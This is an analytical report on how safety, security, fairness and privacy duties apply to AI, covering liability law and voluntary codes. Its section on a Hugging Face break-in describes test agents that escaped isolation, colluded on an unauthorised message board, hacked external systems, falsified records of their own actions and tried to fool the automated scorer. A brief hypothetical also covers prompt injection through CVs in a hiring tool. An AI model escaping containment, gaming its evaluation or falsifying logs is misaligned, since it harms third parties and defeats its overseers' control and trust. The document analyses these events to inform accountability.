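Lawyers assess whether each use of data is permitted, which is a yes-or-no question with no unit of measurement. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs one of six lawful bases for using personal data, such as consent or the need to carry out a contract. It must also specify its purpose and generally can't reuse the data for an incompatible one. The duty continues for as long as the company holds the data, which it may not keep in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires.

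For disclosure, computer scientists have a precise test called differential privacy. Imagine running the same analysis on two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains your record and the other doesn't. The analysis M includes some randomness, so it can give various results. It satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible results S:

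P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing your record can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can affect what outsiders see, so a smaller value gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, at ε = 1 about 2.7, and at ε = 10 about 22,000.

Someone trying to guess whether your record is in the data might start out thinking the chances are even. A result with ε = 1 can then raise their confidence to 73% at most. With ε = 10, the limit is above 99.99%, which is hardly any protection.

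An analyst can publish a count with differential privacy by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. Developers can train a neural network similarly, by limiting how much each record can change the model and adding noise to every update. They usually use a slightly looser version of the definition, and they have to decide what counts as one record. If each document counts as one record, someone who wrote hundreds of documents gets a much weaker guarantee.

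Privacy losses add up, so two analyses of the same data with ε = 1 can together have an ε of 2. A company that sets a limit on total privacy loss must stop releasing results when it reaches it, whereas security teams can never stop testing. The GDPR doesn't specify a value for ε, and in practice the developer usually chooses it.

A promise to "protect privacy" should cover both whether a company had the right to use the data and whether its model reveals that data. A company could train a model with a low ε, meaning a strong differential privacy guarantee, on data it had no right to use. It could also get everyone's valid consent and then release a model that reproduces their records.

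### Are frontier safety frameworks really about security?

Singhal contrasts safety and security in three ways. First, people measure safety against the risk that society will tolerate, and security against a policy that the system's owner writes. Second, safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who use it, while engineers often enforce security at the boundary of a single component. Third, safety work can stop at a tolerable risk, at least until conditions change. Because attackers adapt, security work has no equivalent endpoint, only acceptance criteria that the owner chooses.

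Singhal then applies these contrasts to frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers define dangerous capability levels and commit to safeguards for models that reach them. Singhal concludes that the frameworks are closer to security than to safety on all three counts.

The case is strongest on reference. Developers choose the risks, set the thresholds and decide whether their own safeguards are good enough. Meta's framework, for example, allows work to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta judges what is acceptable. California's law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. Singhal thinks this reinforces the arrangement.

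ISO/IEC Guide 51 expressly allows a manufacturer to carry out the risk assessment, so a developer that assesses its own product is following ordinary safety practice. The guide also lists cost-effectiveness and fitness for purpose alongside society's values as ways to determine what risk is tolerable. But estimating a risk is different from deciding how much of it other people should bear, and the frameworks leave both to the developer.

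The evidence on scope is mixed. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. This arrangement looks like access control, a standard security technique, but it also reflects a judgment about the wider system: that the same model carries different risks depending on who uses it.

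The argument is weaker when applied to end states. Safety work normally ends with a claim about the remaining risk, and Anthropic makes such a claim when it calls a model's alignment risk "very low" and releases the model. But nobody outside the company has agreed that this level is low enough.

The best reply to Singhal is that the paper's definition of security also covers some safety requirements. The paper takes security to mean enforcing a policy that divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones. Khlaaf's lane-boundary rule for self-driving cars fits that definition, because engineers write the rule and enforce it on one component. But it is still a safety requirement, because they derived it from a danger to other people. The frameworks' categories for biological, chemical and cyber risk also start from harm to the public.

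Singhal accepts that these categories concern harm and that the safeguards may reduce it. But Singhal objects that developers measure what a model can do and how tightly they have contained it, and never compare the result with a level of risk that society has accepted. This narrower claim is sound. The frameworks have safety aims, but much of the evidence that developers meet them is the kind a security team would produce. An outsider could use a framework to check whether a developer had followed its own policy, but not whether the policy was strict enough.

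### One hiring tool and four tests

In a hypothetical example, a software vendor runs a tool that ranks job applications for a large employer. The employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and asks for evidence on all four duties.

For safety, an engineer looks for ways the tool could injure someone or damage property. Because the tool only sorts office documents, the engineer finds no credible way it could do either, and it passes easily.

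For security, the vendor defines the attacker as an applicant who hides instructions to the model in a CV, has no inside knowledge and can apply ten times. The vendor will accept an attack success rate of up to 2%. Testers play 200 such applicants, and two of them get an unqualified candidate to the top of the list, a rate of 1%. The tool passes against this attacker, but the test does not cover a bribed employee.

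The tool fails on fairness. A statistician finds that it selected 300 people from one group and 200 from the other, a ratio of 0.67. With numbers this large, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the vendor has no study showing that the rankings predict job performance.

A lawyer checking the tool for privacy discovers that the vendor also used the CVs to train a separate product that estimates salaries for recruiters. The vendor trained the salary model with ε = 1, so it would reveal little about any one applicant. The tool still fails on privacy because the applicants supplied their CVs for one vacancy and the vendor has no lawful basis for the new use.

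The vendor could advertise the tool as "safe and secure" without saying anything false. But it couldn't say whether it had kept one combined promise to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" unless that promise required the tool to pass all four tests. An average of the four results would hide both failures. Better security wouldn't help the applicants the tool unfairly rejected, and the engineer who cleared it of physical hazards had no reason to look at selection rates.

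The tests compare as follows, with privacy split in two because permission and disclosure need different evidence:

| Duty | Unit | Threshold | Who sets it | When work may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Probability and severity of harm | Tolerable risk | Society, through regulators and standards; for frontier AI, mostly the developer | When the remaining risk is tolerable, subject to review |
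| Security | Share of goals a stated attacker achieves in a stated number of attempts | A maximum success rate | The system's owner | Only until attackers adapt |
| Fairness | Ratio or difference between groups | 0.8 for selection rates in US hiring; others vary by measure | Regulators and courts, or whoever picks the measure | When the results pass or the tool is valid, until the next review |
| Privacy (permission) | Yes or no for each use | A lawful basis and a compatible purpose | Legislators and courts | When the company no longer holds the data |
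| Privacy (disclosure) | ε | A total privacy budget | Usually the developer | When releases end, at the latest once the budget runs out |

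## Who is liable when something goes wrong

The failures of the hiring tool in that example would lead to separate legal cases, and winning one would not help the people in the other. In the United States, rejected applicants would normally sue the employer that used the tool and would have to show that it put their group at a disadvantage. In the EU, applicants whose CVs the vendor reused for its salary product could complain about the vendor to a data protection authority without showing that anyone treated them unfairly.

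Neither the EU nor the US has a general law against failing to be "safe, secure and trustworthy". Mostly separate bodies of law cover the four duties, and they differ in who is liable and what a claimant must prove.

### Safety: careless companies and defective products

People whom an AI system injures can usually sue for negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused their injury as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand offered a way to decide what reasonable care requires. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution and

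B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a $50,000 precaution would remove a 1-in-100 chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, so a reasonable company would pay for the precaution. Courts rarely have figures this good, and an adaptive attacker makes P especially hard to estimate.

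Product liability depends more on the condition of the product than on the conduct of its maker. In the US, a claimant can argue that the design was defective or that the maker failed to warn of a danger, although in many states the tests for these claims come close to negligence. Courts have also not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The judge limited the claims to the app's design and excluded the ideas it expressed.

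Claimants often combine these theories. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a case in which a woman alleged negligence, design defect, failure to warn and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. She says she reported the stalker's account to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the account. If she can prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen what happened next.

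The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones remain under rules from 1985. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

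Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that the claimant did not use professionally. According to its preamble, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. European legislators therefore kept safety apart from fairness and privacy but joined it to security in one respect. A product can be defective because it lacks the cybersecurity needed to keep people safe, and the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the hacker who exploited the defect.

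A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people with claims outside product liability, including some discrimination claims. It would have let courts presume in certain cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it, and did so later that year. An applicant who sues a careless AI developer over an unfair rejection still has to rely on the fault rules of one of the EU's 27 countries.

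### Security: the attacker and the defender

A security failure usually has two possible defendants, the person who broke in and the company that failed to keep them out. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and it lets victims sue the intruder, typically if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. EU countries have similar offences under a 2013 directive. But attackers are often abroad or unidentified, so victims who want compensation tend to sue the company.

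An organisation isn't liable merely because it was hacked. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU considered a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed the data of millions of people. It held that a successful attack doesn't prove that an organisation's security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its security was appropriate. This considerably helps claimants who can't inspect the organisation's systems.

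The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers of software and connected devices more specific duties. Most of these, including designing products securely and repairing vulnerabilities, apply from December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act does not itself entitle victims to compensation, but a breach of its requirements may help them prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

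Every US state requires companies to notify people when someone steals certain kinds of personal information. California also lets consumers sue for statutory damages of roughly $100 to $800 each if poor security led to the theft of certain unencrypted personal data. Because these laws depend on personal data, a company would probably have nobody to notify under them if thieves copied only its most dangerous model.

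A single breach can also involve several companies. In November 2025 hackers took names, email addresses and other details of OpenAI users from Mixpanel, an analytics firm. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025), a user sued both companies within weeks, arguing that they had broken common law duties, California law and an implied contract to protect the data. The user asked for damages and better security, and could sue without anyone first finding the hackers.

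### Fairness: the employer, the lender and sometimes the vendor

Discrimination law mostly applies to the organisation that makes the decision. In the US this is usually the employer or lender, regardless of who built its software. New York City's hiring-audit law also places its main duty on the organisation using the tool. A claimant can try to prove intentional discrimination or, for many employment claims, rely on the adverse impact test described earlier, which doesn't require intent. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, victims of adverse impact can obtain back pay and a change of practice, but only victims of intentional discrimination can obtain compensatory and punitive damages, which are capped at $300,000 per person for the largest employers.

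Individuals may have to bring more adverse impact cases themselves, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcement in this area a low priority. The order did not remove people's right to sue, but a rejected applicant lacks a federal agency's investigative powers.

In the EU, a claimant first establishes facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the employer then has to disprove it. Those facts are hard to get. Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company rejected twice, wanted to know whom it had hired instead. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could take the company's silence into account.

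*Mobley v. Workday* tests when the vendor is liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the adverse impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley had plausibly alleged that the employers delegated their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others to Workday's software. The judge contrasted the software with a spreadsheet or an email program, which plays no comparable part in the decision. The judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency.

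In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Both early rulings let the case proceed, first against Workday and then on behalf of a group, but neither finally decided whether Workday was the employers' agent, whether the group claim could stand or whether the software discriminated.

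The agency theory would make a vendor's liability depend on how much of the decision it takes over. A vendor that automatically rejects applicants is more exposed than one that gives a recruiter a score to consider. A company that only licenses a general-purpose model to the vendor is even further from the decision. Such companies are the typical signatories of voluntary AI codes, so they are promising to meet a duty of fairness for which the law will usually hold someone else liable.

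### Privacy: whoever decides what the data are for

The GDPR divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the hiring example, the employer is the controller for recruitment and the vendor is its processor. When the vendor uses the same CVs to train a salary model, it becomes a controller for that use because it chose the purpose, but it remains a processor for recruitment.

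Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the regulation. Controllers are liable for the harm their unlawful processing causes. Processors are liable only if they break the rules specific to processors or go against the controller's lawful instructions. If both are responsible, the victim can recover the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other. This largely solves the problem of many hands for the victim, who doesn't have to work out how much each company contributed.

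A claimant still has to show actual harm. In 2023 the Court of Justice heard the case of a man upset that Austria's postal service had linked him to a political party. It held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself justify compensation, but that the harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. In the Bulgarian case it added that fear of future misuse can count as harm.

Authorities can impose fines without proof of harm. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for using data without a lawful basis or breaking the regulation's core principles. The maximum for many other breaches is half that. Fines go to the state and do not compensate anyone.

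The US has no equivalent general law. About 20 states have broad privacy statutes, but individuals can rarely sue under them. California lets consumers sue over certain data thefts, but mostly leaves it to state officials to act against companies that misuse the data they hold. A Californian may therefore have a better claim when a hacker steals their records than when a company uses them without permission.

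| Duty | Who is usually liable | What the claimant must prove | Main remedies | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The manufacturer, or anyone who was careless | A defect or carelessness that caused the damage | Compensation | Injured people |
| Security | The attacker, and the defender if its security was inadequate | Intentional access, or inadequate security (in the EU, data controllers must prove theirs was appropriate) | Criminal penalties, fines, compensation | Prosecutors, regulators, people whose data was stolen |
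| Fairness | The employer or lender, sometimes the vendor | Intent, or an unequal effect that the defendant can't justify | Compensation, back pay, a change of practice | Rejected applicants, equality agencies |
| Privacy | The controller, and the processor for its own breaches | A breach, plus actual harm for compensation | Fines, orders, compensation | Data protection authorities, US states, affected people |

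Lawyers can still combine several duties in one lawsuit. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office accused them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe and objected to the collection of children's data without meaningful parental oversight. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, the complaint has ten counts. Four concern unfair and deceptive practices, negligence and product liability account for two each, and the last two allege public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. PPC Land (2026) reported that the state wants damages, an injunction, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation.

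Combining product liability and deception counts in one state complaint does little to blur accountability. The state has to prove each count separately, so a judge can dismiss the product liability counts and keep the deception counts. A voluntary code could work the same way if it gave each pledge its own test.

### What signing a voluntary code changes

Victims seldom gain a right to sue when a company signs a code. A pledge made to a government or to the public is not normally a contract, and even if it were, victims would have to show that the parties meant to give people like them enforceable rights. Under a narrow exception recognised by American courts, a company that undertakes to protect others and does so carelessly may be liable for physical harm if its carelessness made the danger worse or people relied on its protection.

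A code matters more if the company's promise turns out to be false. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices, as do many state laws. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. In 2020 the FTC reached a settlement with Zoom, which had advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption" for video calls but provided weaker encryption. Zoom had made the claim voluntarily, but it still had to be true. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, although they often can under state law.

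Public statements about corporate responsibility can also lead to liability. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Nike's statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, which allowed a false advertising case to proceed. The parties later settled. An AI company's account of how it tests its models might also count as commercial speech if the company uses it to attract customers.

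Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it claims to follow, but only if the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified". The breach must also be likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy. A pledge to have outside experts test every new model before release could be firm enough, but a pledge to develop "trustworthy AI" almost certainly would not be.

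That requirement deals with vagueness, not bundling. If a company firmly promises that its product is both encrypted and free of tracking, it has made a false statement if either part is untrue. Joining the two duties doesn't protect the company and may expose it to more claims. None of the three words in "safe, secure and trustworthy" specifies what the company will do, so a court may dismiss the whole phrase as advertising talk. Splitting it into three equally vague promises would not help a claimant.

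A code can also serve as evidence of what reasonable care requires. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt sensible precautions. A company can therefore be negligent even if it follows its industry's code. Breaking the code doesn't automatically make a company negligent either, because courts are wary of punishing companies for setting themselves a higher standard than the law does. A code that names a responsible party for each duty, as Canada's does, should be more useful as evidence than one that doesn't.

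California has gone further with SB 53, which since January 2026 has let the state enforce a large developer's own published safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had classified as a "high" cybersecurity risk. But as Singhal points out, the law creates no new liability for harm that AI causes. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers gave up liability provisions before it passed.

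The FTC is now testing how far the older law on deception reaches. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

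A subpoena requests evidence and does not establish that a company did anything wrong. But the inquiries could show whether the FTC regards general statements about AI safety as specific enough to be false. They also bring safety, security and privacy before one agency under one statute. Consumer protection law can cover all three because it mainly addresses whether a company misled or unfairly harmed its customers. It is much less suited to deciding how safe a model should have been.

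### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers because they would have interfered with the measurement. The AI agents taking the test were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained "limited private data". They also copied some private test material to a public page. The main model responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

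Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first disclosure to say that the agents had also used accounts at four other services during the incident.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. It found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been set impossible tasks. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system, not to steal the answers.

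METR's evidence is much better on the agents' motives than on OpenAI's conduct. Its staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI did not pay for the work, although it provided free use of its models. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, makes clear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's possible carelessness therefore comes from the company itself.

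### Who was the adversary, and which duty failed?

To Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were attackers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway, while others refused. But computer crime law punishes people and companies, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the unauthorised access. OpenAI says that no human directed it, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. If that is right, there may be no one to convict, even though a person who did the same thing deliberately could go to prison.

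The break-in was a security failure for OpenAI as well as the safety failure described earlier, because the agents got past the barriers meant to contain them and later gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Nobody has suggested that the agents treated any group unfairly, so discrimination law has no role. Privacy law may apply if the "limited private data" included users' names or messages, which would count as personal data, but not if it consisted only of test questions and company secrets.

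The company missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the security team dealt with a related problem in early July, its leaders did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This is evidence against separating duties too sharply, because one team had seen a sign of misbehaviour that another team needed to know about.

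### Which reports did SB 53 require?

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify, and the break-in fits none of them easily:

- The clause on access to model weights, described earlier, requires death or injury, and there is no sign of either.
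- The clause on loss of control over a model has the same requirement. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but no one was hurt.
- Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts, but the law reserves this term for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.
- The clause on models that deceive their developer, also described earlier, requires a materially greater catastrophic risk and exempts deception that a test was designed to provoke.

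The last category comes closest. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained some falsification. The test measured hacking ability, so the exemption for tests of deception probably wouldn't apply. However, the falsification was small in scale, and Greenblatt reported that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They usually targeted the automated scorer.

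*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. That seems a fair reading of the text, but it exposes a flaw in the law, which here treats a failure of security as if it were a failure of safety. Security incidents often cause no physical injury, so a threshold based on injury will miss most of them, including ones that give early warning of something worse. OpenAI itself later asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, also argued that California needed to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

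OpenAI's public disclosure came sooner than SB 53 would have required, but it was voluntary and followed Hugging Face's own announcement. Breach notification laws could have required Hugging Face to report separately if the stolen data included the kinds of personal information those laws cover. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began two months too late to apply.

### Who could be liable?

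Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence and would have good evidence of carelessness. OpenAI admits it did not run its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that its ordinary customer setup made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test.

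OpenAI could have greatly reduced the probability of harm (P in Hand's formula) with tools it already had. Its best defense is that some safeguards would have defeated the purpose of the test. That reasonably excuses making the models less likely to refuse, but it does not obviously excuse leaving them unmonitored, since a monitor can raise an alarm without changing what a model does.

The parties would also argue over whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI might not have been able to predict those flaws, but after the warnings in May and June it had reason to expect that the agents would look for a way out.

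Hugging Face's biggest problem in suing OpenAI for negligence might be that California courts generally don't allow such claims for purely financial harm. After a gas leak near Los Angeles, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover lost income unless they had also suffered injury or property damage. Hugging Face would have to argue that the damage to its systems was property damage, or that it had a special relationship with OpenAI. It may not want to sue anyway, since its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for collaborating.

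Product liability is a poor fit because the main model was never for sale. The EU's new directive also excludes claims by companies and does not cover products placed on the market before December 2026. If OpenAI's agents took personal data, the people concerned might sue OpenAI, or they might sue Hugging Face because its defences failed. Hugging Face could point out that the flaws in its platform were previously unknown. It is unclear whether OpenAI would count as a controller under the GDPR, because nobody at the company decided to collect the data.

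The most advanced case is California's. Attorney General Bonta's office opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. It sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state mainly argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive and that its risky practices are a public nuisance. It wants the court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

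OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and it points to its published reports and stronger safeguards. Other companies having the same problem is at most a partial defence, for the reason Hand gave about tugboats. The reports help OpenAI more because they weaken Bonta's complaint about a lack of transparency, although OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation.

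The deception argument depends on exactly what OpenAI promised. The state would have a strong case if OpenAI had said that it monitored all its tests, but a much weaker one if it had said only that it took safety and security seriously. OpenAI may also have made firmer commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relying on a Politico report, described a binding agreement from 2025, when Bonta cleared the company's restructuring. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The state can enforce such an agreement directly, unlike a pledge in a voluntary code.

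To prove nuisance, the state doesn't have to show a broken promise, but it does have to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. But lead paint was already in many thousands of homes, whereas the danger here is largely what future agents might do. Even if the state wins on both arguments, the remedies it has asked for would not compensate Hugging Face.

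## How voluntary codes divide and combine the duties

Few people can sue over a broken voluntary pledge, but courts can treat a false one as deception, and journalists can embarrass a signatory that breaks one. In either case, the pledge has to be specific enough for someone to show that it was false or broken. Codes vary greatly in how specific they are, as do clauses within the same code. For any clause, a reader needs to know what it guards against, what would count as keeping it, who has to act and who checks.

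### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments. The White House (2023) listed the next eight as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (White House, 2024) added Apple as the sixteenth.

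The document groups eight commitments under three principles. It rarely specifies what would show that a company had kept a commitment, so the last column of this table lists evidence an outsider might look for.

| Principle | Commitment | Duties involved | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1. Red-teaming for weapons, cyber and self-replication risks, and for bias | Safety, security, fairness | Test results for each risk |
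| Safety | 2. Sharing information about risks and attempts to get round safeguards | Safety, security | Membership of an industry forum |
| Security | 3. Protecting unreleased model weights | Security | Access limits, an insider-threat programme |
| Security | 4. Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | Security, safety | A published bounty programme |
| Trust | 5. Marking AI-generated audio and images | None of the four directly | Watermarks in a sample of outputs |
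| Trust | 6. Reporting publicly on capabilities, limits and societal risks | Safety, fairness | A report for each major release |
| Trust | 7. Research on societal risks | Fairness, privacy, safety | Hard to say |
| Trust | 8. Using AI for society's greatest challenges | None of the four | Hard to say |

The commitment on model weights is the most specific. A signatory has to limit access to people whose job requires it, run a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". An auditor with access to the company could check the first two fairly quickly, but the third is open to dispute because "appropriately" is vague.

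The seventh commitment is very different. In its title, companies promise to prioritise research on societal risks, including "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". In one of the two sentences that follow, they "recognize the importance" of avoiding bias and discrimination. In the other, which does not mention bias or discrimination, they "commit generally" to "advancing privacy" and research on AI safety, "empowering" their trust and safety teams, managing AI risks proactively and keeping children safe.

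It seems reasonable to read the title as part of the promise, as a defender of the text could, but the title concerns only research. A company could publish excellent papers on bias while selling a biased product and still keep its word.

Suppose a reporter finds that a signatory has closed its bias research group. The company could point to a new child safety team and a paper on how models work internally, because the clause covers both and doesn't state whether progress on one item excuses neglect of another. If each item had its own clause, the reporter could ask about bias alone. It would still be hard to show that the company had neglected its duty, though, because "advancing" and "empowering" are too vague to establish how much work is enough.

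The fourth commitment also combines two duties in one clause, since the weaknesses that outsiders report can include unsafe behaviour as well as security holes. It is still easy to check, because a company either has a reward programme that covers its AI systems or doesn't. But a company can comply by adding its AI systems to an existing programme for security bugs, in which case the check would show very little about safety.

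The commitments are also limited in scope, which matters most for fairness. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models that are more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, including GPT-4. Those commitments do not cover a recruitment tool based on an older model, the kind of product at issue in Derek Mobley's case against Workday. A company that never overtakes its leading competitor might have no models within scope.

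The researchers who later scored companies on these commitments had to write their own scoring rules, since the text didn't supply any.

### Canada's table of duties

Canada's federal industry department published its code for generative AI in September 2023 (ISED, 2023). The code has six outcomes and 18 measures. Unlike the White House text, it has a table that assigns each measure to the developer, to the "manager" who runs the system, or to both. The assignments also depend on whether the system is available to the public. For a public system, 16 measures apply to the developer and six to the manager.

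These are the measures closest to the four duties:

| Measure | Outcome it comes under | Developer | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess foreseeable harm, including from malicious use | Safety | Yes | Yes |
| Create safeguards against malicious use | Safety | Yes | No |
| Check training data for bias | Fairness and Equity | Yes | No |
| Test for biased output before release | Fairness and Equity | Yes | No |
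| Monitor for harmful uses or effects after release | Human Oversight and Monitoring | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce cyber-security risk | Validity and Robustness | Yes | Only for public systems |
| Protect personal data | None | – | – |

The code covers security in two places. Attacks on the system come under "Validity and Robustness", along with performance benchmarks, and malicious use of the system comes under "Safety". This could confuse a reader who looks for security under one heading, but it does little damage to accountability because each measure is listed separately with a named duty holder. A company that has done nothing about data poisoning can't meet that duty by citing its safeguards against fraud.

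Fairness is a more serious problem. Both fairness measures apply only to developers, although the outcome refers to impacts during "development and deployment". Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise loan applications. The developer can test whether the model writes differently about men and women in general, but it doesn't have the bank's customers, lending criteria or staff, who may read a lukewarm summary as a reason to refuse a loan. The bank has all of these, and discrimination law will usually hold it responsible as the lender, but the code doesn't require it to test for bias.

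The bank must still assess foreseeable harms, which for a lending tool surely include discrimination, and monitor the system in use. But neither measure requires it to compare groups, and without a comparison it is unlikely to find discrimination. If the bank retrained the model on its own records, it might also count as a developer, because the code defines developing to include collecting and processing data.

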